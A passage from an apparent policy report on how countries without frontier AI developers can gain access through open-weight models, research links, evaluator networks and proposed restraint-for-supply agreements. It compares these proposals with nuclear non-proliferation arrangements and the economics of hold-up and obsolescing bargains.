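Building alone is expensive at every layer. At $3 an hour for each H100, one successful training run at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million, some 40,000 times the computing bill for the last stage of Sahabat-AI. That excludes salaries, data and failed attempts, and the resulting model would be nearly two years out of date. Späth concludes that no country except the United States and China can secure every layer for itself, whatever it spends, and that the realistic choice is between forms of "managed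 dependency".

For most public services that conclusion looks right, and an adapted open-weight model is a cheap way to manage the dependency. It will answer questions about pensions, for example, slightly less well than the best closed model, but no foreign government can switch it off. Europe has a harder choice because it could afford to support its own developers. GPPi notes that this would give Europe more flexibility but require more investment and, for now, result in weaker models.

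Cyber defence is the main exception. A central bank that uses last year's model to look for flaws may face attackers who have this year's, so it has good reason to apply for restricted access despite the risk of losing it. It can also keep an open-weight model running, so that it could at least continue with less capable checks if another order suddenly cut off that access.

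## Research links and jointly built models

A country that rents or downloads a model learns how to use it but not how to build one. It can learn some of this through research cooperation. A doctoral student in a good laboratory abroad learns how to clean training data, why training runs fail and which published results are reliable. A shared supercomputer lets a university train models that it could not afford to train alone. Government testers who work with foreign colleagues find out earlier what new models can do. If they help write the tests, they also have some influence over what other countries accept as safe.

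### What law and secrecy keep out of reach

Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. *§ 734.13 Export*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies this rule to source code but not to compiled programs. Universities are among the usual holders of licences for such exports, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, and sharing technology with foreigners who have permanent residence in the United States doesn't require a licence.

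Most academic AI research is exempt from these controls. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts published information, ordinary university courses, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. A Kenyan student in California can therefore take a machine learning course and work on a professor's next paper without a licence. But if a chipmaker shares a controlled design file with the project, the file stays controlled. If a company that pays for a joint laboratory decides to keep a result secret, the result loses its exemption, and foreign members of the team may need a licence to see it.

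The licence requirements for advanced AI chips in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* do not apply to deemed exports, so they don't stop a foreign engineer at an American company from working on a chip that the company could not ship to the engineer's home country. The regulation is stricter about the newest transistor designs and some quantum technology, where access by citizens of China, Russia and certain other countries generally requires a licence.

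Company secrecy is therefore the greater obstacle in AI. Frontier developers rarely publish what data they used, in what proportions, or how they fixed a failing training run. They also rely more on trade secrets than on patents, which anyone can read. People in another country usually learn a trade secret only when someone who knows it moves there.

### Apertus and shared training in Europe

Universities can still build respectable open models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to release the open-weight model Apertus in September 2025, and published its training methods. Their wider research programme began with about 20 million Swiss francs and now involves more than 800 researchers. It has over 20 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running continuously.

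The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for the Indonesian model, training it took:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixteenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, and Colossus 2 could do it in about three hours. Even so, Swiss students and engineers had worked through every stage of training a large model, which few people outside the leading companies have done.

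Other excluded countries helped run Apertus once it was built, but did not help train it. Cloud providers and laboratories in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway and Australia pooled computing so that people anywhere could use the model free of charge, according to the Dhaka Courier. The service depends on their continued contributions. A university in a poorer country can also download the model, but Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an open licence is of little use to people without the data, machines and expertise to run the system.

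Sharing the training itself is harder, because chips in different countries exchange results slowly. GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol are working on this through federated learning, in which each centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model, so the data never leaves the country. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents this as a way for governments to pool machines without sharing sensitive records. The project is a test of the method, since Bristol's supercomputer has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.4 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

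The same article describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium, whose members include supercomputing centres in the United States and in excluded countries. They share expertise and infrastructure to build very large models for science and engineering. This gives excluded countries a rare way to work with American laboratories, though on scientific models rather than the general-purpose ones that companies sell.

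### Public computing for researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared US computing scheme for academics, has supported more than 800 projects since 2024 with help from over 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF planned a single $35 million award for a centre to run it, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The scheme connects "U.S. researchers and educators" to computing, data and models, so a researcher in Nairobi would normally have to join an American institution to benefit, which adds to the reasons to emigrate.

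All members of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which funds shared supercomputers in Europe, are excluded from frontier AI training. They include Serbia, North Macedonia and Turkey as well as the EU states, and the budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion. Researchers compete for free computing time on machines such as Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips. A scientist in Skopje can therefore use a computer that North Macedonia could not have bought. But Jupiter would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if a single project used the whole machine.

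Lending computing time more widely carries legal risk. The operator of a public supercomputer with industrial partners in China or Russia would have to check whether the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to it.

### The network of government evaluators

Governments cooperate most regularly on testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. In December 2025 it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only the United States trains frontier models. Kenya is the only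 African member, and China, India and the UAE are not members.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside testers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability and keep records that let others compare results, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute added advice for testers with little money, who should first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with a cheap test and go deeper only if it turns up something. This approach suits Kenya better than a procedure designed for a large British team.

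In return, small members can help test models in languages other than English. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An American developer might have missed this weakness, which matters to anyone running a public service in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur.

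The network has announced no common budget or computing pool, so each government pays for its own institute. Canada, for example, set aside C$50 million over five years. Membership also does not include early access to models. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 because they had their own agreements with the company. Members without such an agreement may not learn of a new danger any earlier than everyone else.

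Governments can also engage with developers through joint declarations. In November 2026, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security alongside other governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a "common responsibility" for AI that is safe and widely available. The useful next step for a government without a frontier developer would be a testing agreement with a company that signed.

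### The Oxford proposal for a multinational developer

Some researchers want excluded countries to build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford, proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing that are too small to sustain frontier development alone. It names no members, though most of its examples are European and its figures also cover Canada and Japan.

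The economic argument for building models jointly is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. Member countries would share the cost of training, then run the finished model separately and pay for their own use. A few central sites would bring the best researchers together. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and would get access to the models in proportion to their contribution.

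Much training data is already public, so pooling would help mainly with the rest, which is expensive. Members would share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and some of their companies might license private records to the project.

The technical plan depends on doing some things differently from the American companies. Members would share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, and then adapt the resulting model to their own needs. They would fund many small experiments and a few very large training runs. Researchers would concentrate on reasoning and reliability, where a new method might make up for a smaller computing cluster. Hospitals and banks might also pay for a reliable model that they control, even if it were slightly less capable than the best.

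The projected costs rise fast:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues extrapolated these figures from past trends and warn that they are uncertain. The figures already look low, because the chips alone for a cluster matching Colossus 2 would cost about $12 billion, twice what they projected for a whole cluster in 2026. A developer also has to pay for failed runs, experiments, salaries and the next cluster.

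Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, also favours such a project in principle. In an interview with Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he estimated that the whole programme would cost about $500 billion over four years, and $100 billion more for every six months of delay. It would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, or five times the capacity of Colossus 2. Leicht thinks the rich democracies could afford this together, but that no treasury would agree to it because the project has no clear way to earn the money back.

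### What the figure of 87 researchers means

The proposal's best-known finding is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who listed "machine learning" as a field in October 2025.

A French researcher who has spent twenty years at Google in California therefore counts towards the 87. The figure includes every eminent researcher with some tie to an excluded country, without showing how many live in one or would move back. Citations also accumulate over decades, and many of the engineers who can run a training job on 100,000 chips are young and publish little. The project would have to recruit these engineers too, competing with companies that can offer very high pay and the world's largest machines.

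### Whether the project would end exclusion

Current European plans would narrow exclusion without ending it. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender, for up to seven sites, only on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If all seven were running at the end of 2028 with chips of today's speed, and the largest American site had kept growing at its recent rate, the seven together would have about a tenth of that site's capacity. Newer chips would raise that share, but the European capacity would be split between locations and shared with other customers. The planned €30 billion is about 7 per cent of Leicht's estimate.

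Even with more money, the members would still depend on American hardware. According to the proposal's own notes, the project would need American-designed chips. Leicht adds that its engineers would at first need American coding agents too, and doubts that the US government would let a foreign project have either the chips or the agents if the result were a powerful model outside US control. Members that raised enough money could therefore still be blocked by US law, unless the US government led or backed the project.

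The US government may also object to separate alliances. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the US. The immediate target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Canadian developer. It is not publicly known whether the Department sent the letter.

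Countries outside the group would gain less. Kenya and Peru, for example, lack the computing capacity that defines a bridge power. They might join as research partners or use what the members release, but they would have little say in what the project built.

Critics of jointly built models think excluded countries should aim lower. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that middle powers form partnerships built on complementary strengths rather than pursue an independence they cannot achieve. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most uses. Brookings supports shared training runs, but mainly for factories, power grids and hospitals.

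The projects countries have started are closer to what the critics advised. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips to build models for robots and industry. The Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September 2026, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). A company that spans two countries can share costs much sooner than a treaty organisation with twenty members. Even if the Oxford plan produced a model behind the frontier, its members would still have experienced engineers, good data and a system that no foreign supplier could switch off.

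### When trained researchers leave, return or keep ties

Research links also make it easier for people to leave. Canada is the best-known case in AI. Forster (2026) notes in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* that the country's universities shaped the field, but the biggest AI companies grew up abroad. Ilya Sutskever earned his doctorate in Toronto and co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. But Aidan Gomez, another Toronto student, worked at Google on the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and then co-founded Cohere in Toronto.

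Large poor countries can gain from emigration even when few people return. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found that the chance of an American work visa led many Indians to study computing. The United States admitted only some of them, and those who stayed in India or came back helped to build its software industry. Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport studied 127 countries in 2008 and found that those with few educated people and a low rate of skilled emigration tended to gain. Countries that lost a large share of their graduates tended to be worse off, and more countries lost than gained.

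AI research is closer to the case where a country loses from emigration, because a small country may have only a few dozen people able to lead a laboratory. If ten of them leave, their students may be left without supervisors. But the outflow can slow, as it has in India. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracks authors at a leading AI conference, found that nearly all of those who earned their first degree in India were abroad in 2019, but about a fifth were working in India by 2022.

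Emigrants can also help from a distance. In a study of Indian patents, Ajay Agrawal and colleagues found that emigration on average weakened access to knowledge for inventors who stayed home, but that contacts abroad contributed to some of the most valuable inventions. An emigrant who co-supervises students or tests a model in a home language may help the country more than one who returns to a department without computers.

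How much research scientists produce after returning home depends largely on the resources they have there. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie studied foreign scientists with American doctorates, some of whom had to go home under the terms of their Fulbright grants. Those who went to poor countries had weaker research records than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, while those who went to rich countries did about as well. China's Young Thousand Talents programme gave returning scientists generous funding. Dongbo Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that these scientists led more published research than comparable scientists who had remained abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams.

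A scholarship that only requires graduates to come home may therefore waste their training. A government would do better to include a post and two or three years of computing time in the scholarship. A small group of returning researchers could adapt and test open-weight models on a cluster of 64 H100s, which would cost about $1.7 million a year at $3 an hour each.

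## Agreements that exchange restraint for supply

In the agreements that supply chips to the Gulf states, the buyer commits to investment and security but remains free to train any model it can. Under a different kind of agreement, a country would promise not to do frontier training, or to do it only under supervision, and would get models, chips or money in return. No government has signed one for AI, but governments have made similar exchanges over nuclear energy since the 1960s, and most of the AI proposals borrow from them.

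### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out what states get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. It affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help should do so, with particular regard for developing countries. But the article does not entitle any country to a reactor, a set quantity of fuel or a particular price.

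It also doesn't mention enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Iran insists that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, and the United States has long disputed this.

Direct aid under this bargain has been modest. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s and served about 150 countries, or around €600,000 per country. That pays for training and some hospital equipment but is far less than a power station costs.

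### The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium

The United Arab Emirates made a more specific exchange. On 21 May 2009 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which took effect that December. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Reprocessing can yield plutonium for weapons. If the UAE broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied.

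The agreement allowed American companies to export nuclear technology to the UAE but did not oblige anyone to sell a reactor. On 27 December 2009 the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. American consent still mattered, because the Korean design contains American technology. The first reactor began commercial operation in April 2021, about four years late, and the fourth in September 2024.

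The UAE also split its fuel purchases among six suppliers, including American, French and Russian ones. Its nuclear company signed the contracts in 2012, and they were worth about $3 billion and covered 15 years. As a result, no single government could easily shut down the plant by stopping deliveries.

The UAE got the reactors it wanted, but it paid full price for them and gave up uranium enrichment, which it could easily do without. It had no enrichment plant, and four reactors would hardly have justified building one. American officials called the promise not to enrich a "gold standard", yet over the next ten years only Taiwan accepted a similar binding ban.

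### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its fuel by buying into a foreign plant. France and four other European countries had founded the enrichment company Eurodif in 1973. Sweden withdrew the next year, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent share through a joint company with France. Iran lent $1 billion to build the plant at Tricastin, in southern France, and gained the right to buy a tenth of its output.

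After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked France to repay the loan. It later revived the programme and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver. The two governments settled the financial dispute at the end of 1991, by which time France had agreed to repay about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received enriched uranium from Tricastin.

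Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, because Iran broke its contracts first and may well have had military reasons for wanting enrichment. But Eurodif does show that a minority stake in a foreign plant gives little protection when the host government blocks deliveries. A government that buys a stake in a foreign AI developer would face the same problem.

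### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier training and check that countries follow them. Members of a supporting Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

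A member's companies could still do frontier training, so the country would give up only unsupervised training. In return, it could buy chips, and the agency would promote research and help spread the benefits of AI. If the country broke the rules, exports to it would stop until it complied.

Verification would start with a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to set it up. Auditors would later check random samples of chips, and chips might carry hardware that confirms their location or disables them unless a certificate is regularly renewed. Most electronics buyers would not notice these measures, because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

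Permission to buy chips would not help Kenya pay for them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can afford them, but Belfield expects that they might resent having to pass an inspection before buying.

### A model trained in America and licensed to allies

The same paper proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies jointly train frontier models at a heavily guarded site in the United States. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers, and the US government would consult them but make the final decisions. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' access depended partly on how much they paid.

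Citizens and companies in member countries could use the finished model over the internet, or the project could send its parameters to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Licence holders could adapt the model and sell access to it in their own countries. Belfield likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would watch for illicit copies and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities.

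The project would eventually buy most or all of the newest chips for a fixed period, then pass them on to members when a better generation arrived. A French or Japanese company could legally do frontier training, but it could not get the chips to do it. The proposal doesn't set a minimum level of access for members or a penalty for a licence holder that breaks the terms. It leaves the terms for countries outside the alliance to further research.

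Training costs have risen a great deal since Belfield wrote this in September 2024, which makes it harder to persuade parliaments to pay for a site in another country.

### Shared benefits in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives more attention to what poorer countries would receive. The title refers to President Eisenhower's December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the founding of the IAEA. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Those that gained most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially in the Global South.

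A member could choose among several benefits, including subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for its specialists, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write these terms from the start, because many developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short. The proposal does not quantify any of the benefits. Another essay, *Sharing the AI Windfall*, also favours using benefits to attract countries into a safety coalition but does not propose a specific agreement.

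Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess one another. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and software.

### A treaty that stops frontier training everywhere

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make the United States and China give up frontier training too. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that an AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

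These limits are low enough that the Swiss model Apertus, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Indonesia could still have adapted Sahabat-AI without asking permission, since the model's last round of training took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

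Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep using existing models, while non-members could not normally buy chips at all. No country would gain a right to another country's models, because Article XIII allows access only if a model's owner grants it. The draft also bans conducting, teaching or publishing research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, which would end many of the research links that excluded countries now use to learn.

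The United States and China would form the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions, including a finding that it had broken the treaty itself. No other member could block a finding against itself. The council could take away a violator's hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, including one in a country that never joined.

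| Proposal | Who may do frontier training | What others receive | Who verifies | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Developers in members with approved regulation | Permission to buy advanced chips | An international AI agency | No chips until the country complies |
| Allied partnership | The joint project in the United States | Remote access or licensed parameters, for allies | The same agency | No penalty set out |
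| Chips for Peace | Regulated developers in member countries | A choice of model access, computing, training or cash | A central body, other members and intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of chips and software |
| Ban on frontier training | Nobody | Monitored chips and existing models | The United States and China, with a technical body | Loss of hardware, sanctions or force |

### How the restraint would end

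A country that gives up training will want to know how long the restriction will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that stated conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly regulate how a single country may leave. Finke recommends limiting AI training for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would determine when development could safely resume.

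A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and the signatories would need to stay ahead of a newcomer. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters before leaving.

Short notice would mainly help the United States and China, which could resume training quickly. A smaller country might have spent years without a large cluster or engineers who had run one, and would leave the treaty further behind than when it joined. So, like the host of a data centre, it would have good reason to ask for places for its engineers, in this case at the sites where supervised training continued.

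### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A country can buy several years' supply of nuclear fuel and store it, which gives it time to find another seller if a contract is broken. It can't store remote access to a model, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 when the company switched off Fable 5. It can keep a downloaded or licensed copy, but it needs chips to run one. It can store chips too, but Belfield points out that they soon fall behind newer ones, which is why the threat of a cut-off is effective in Belfield's proposal.

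Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A supplier that revokes a licence therefore cannot be sure of recovering every copy of the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that once a capable model runs on local machines, outsiders can no longer verify what people use it for.

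Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* argues that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, which makes it hard to agree on what a country should give up. The nuclear distinction is imperfect, since enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work needed for a bomb. Still, inspectors can measure enrichment with an instrument, while no test shows that a model that repairs software will never help someone attack it.

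The level of training that counts as dangerous also keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what now takes 10²⁶ is:

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ = 10²⁴, so t = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A training limit that seems safe today would therefore allow today's frontier models, or better ones, within a few years, whereas the definition of weapons-grade uranium has changed little since 1945. The treaty's managers would have to lower the limit or stop research. Under the draft ban, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days, and the American and Chinese council could extend the change. Other members would then have given up more than they agreed to, without a vote or any extra benefit.

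AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the more basic objection that no group of suppliers controls an AI input that nobody else can provide. Without that control, suppliers can't use access to bargain. Smugglers move chips, Chinese firms may learn to make better ones, and open models may be good enough for most purposes. The article adds that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses almost everywhere. A country that gave up AI capability could therefore lose much more than the UAE did by giving up enrichment.

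Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Frontier training needs so many of the best chips that suppliers can probably control who does it for some years, but they have much less control over who uses a model that is several months old. A promise of restraint can therefore cover frontier training, but suppliers can't credibly threaten to take away all AI if a country breaks it.

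### The case for guaranteed access

If a country gives up a capability and the promised supply doesn't arrive, it has little reason to keep its side of the agreement. North Korea is the clearest nuclear example. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two power reactors, planned for 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

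North Korea had probably begun to cheat when the reactors were only late, so prompt delivery might not have saved the agreement. Still, the freeze on plutonium held for eight years, and most of the oil arrived in that time. The UAE has kept its promise for longer, and it has working reactors and several fuel suppliers. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the view that restraint lasts longer when a country can see what it is getting in return.

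Most of the AI proposals do little to guarantee supply. An ally in the joint project would depend on Washington for each new model, with no agreed minimum. A member of the Secure Chips Agreement could buy chips if it could afford them and Nvidia had enough to sell. *Chips for Peace* comes closest to promising a definite supply, but it leaves the amounts to negotiation.

The ban on frontier training promises members less but would leave them less exposed to a loss of supply. If nobody may train a better model, today's open-weight models would not go out of date. A country could download several before the treaty took effect and run them for as long as it lasted. It would still lack the best closed models and need permission to replace worn-out chips.

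Fairness also affects whether countries would join. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), critics say AI plans led by a "club" of advanced states would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as they believe the nuclear regime did. The paper recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls instead for a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. Chinese institutions have an obvious interest in saying so, but a government in Africa or Latin America could make the same complaint.

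### The case against guaranteed access

Technology supplied for peaceful use can help a country build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in May 1974. India had not joined the NPT, but it had promised Canada that it would use the reactor peacefully.

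O'Keefe worries that a country could similarly accept chips and model parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. Each licensed copy also gives thieves another target, so if twenty countries hold the parameters, thieves need to breach only the least secure of their data centres.

A guarantee of supply also weakens enforcement. All four proposals rely at least partly on control of chips or models, and if the supplier has promised never to cut a country off, that country has less to lose by breaking the rules. The leading countries might then turn sooner to sanctions or force, which would be worse for everyone.

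Technical locks could reduce these risks. A licensed model might run only on chips that need a regularly renewed certificate, so a country that left the agreement would soon be unable to use its copy. But whoever issues the certificates could also cut off a country that had done nothing wrong. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only when several parties approve it. Designers could apply the same idea to running a finished model. If certificates from any three of five members were enough to keep it working, no single government could end the service. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure hardware controls of this general kind are two to five years away.

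The IAEA already has a simpler arrangement for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Donors, including the UAE, contributed about $150 million to pay for it. A member country can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for reasons outside its control, such as a supplier changing its mind, as long as the country is complying with its inspection agreement.

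An AI agreement could copy this. A neutral body would hold the parameters of a capable model, perhaps six months or a year old, and enough chips to run it. If a supplier cut off a member, the body would provide this model as a remote service unless independent inspectors had found a breach. The parameters would stay on the body's machines, so the member could not keep a copy. Running ten copies of a trillion-parameter model would take 160 H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million a year at $3 an hour each. Ten copies might keep a small country's tax office and hospitals running, though probably not its banks and software companies as well.

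## Bargaining power and the risk of losing access

A reserve of models and chips would help a country after its supplier had cut it off. Until then, its position depends on its bargaining power, which weakens once it has spent its money. Before Saudi Arabia builds a data center for American chips, it can wait or invest its capital elsewhere. Once the data center is built, it earns little without chips, and suppliers can ask for more. Even if two partners sign a fair agreement in good faith, five years later only one of them may be able to leave without a serious loss.

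### The hold-up problem

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one partner invests first in something worth much less outside the partnership, and the other can then demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even.

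The publisher then claims that business is bad and offers $3,600. The only other customer nearby would pay $3,500, so the owner accepts. The publisher can take almost $2,000 a day in this way:

$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000

With no other customer nearby, the owner could only move the press, which would then bring in $1,000 a day after running costs. The publisher could take up to $3,000:

$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000

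The other customer therefore protects $1,000 a day of the owner's income without ever using the press.

The press owner can also pressure the publisher for more money. A newspaper can't skip a day, so the owner could pretend the press had broken down and ask for a higher payment. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not, because a book can wait and a press anywhere in the country can print it. A tax office that answers the public through a rented AI model is in the newspaper's position. A university training a small model is more like the book publisher because it can pause the work and move it to another cloud company.

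The owner of a data centre's fixed equipment has less bargaining power once it has invested. Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, is borrowing to buy chips and grid connections. A large tenant could threaten to leave unless Humain cut the rent, and Nvidia could charge more for its next chips. A long lease would protect Humain from a rent cut but not from higher chip prices. If an American company owned the site instead, the host government could raise its taxes or electricity price, and the company couldn't move the building.

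### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the American economist Raymond Vernon described how host governments gain power over foreign investors. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. A country wants a mine but lacks the skills to build one, and the foreign company could invest elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't leave without losing its investment. Local firms learn the work, and the profits leaving the country make the old terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or takes over the mine. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date.

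Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971. Kennecott, one of the owners, had built alliances in Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another owner, had no allies in Chile and received no compensation.

The evidence outside mining is much weaker. Eden and colleagues cite studies in which high-technology manufacturers kept their bargaining power because the host country still wanted their next products. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign car companies before they arrived, when they wanted access to its market. The government lost power once the companies had close ties with local suppliers and buyers.

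An AI data centre resembles a car factory more than a copper mine. The host controls the land and electricity, but the chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a tenant can move its programs to another country far sooner than a mining company can open a new mine. The host also needs the next generation of chips. The foreign supplier may therefore grow stronger over time, the opposite of what Vernon expected. This gives the host more reason to settle training and local computing shares before construction starts.

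### Control of networks as a weapon

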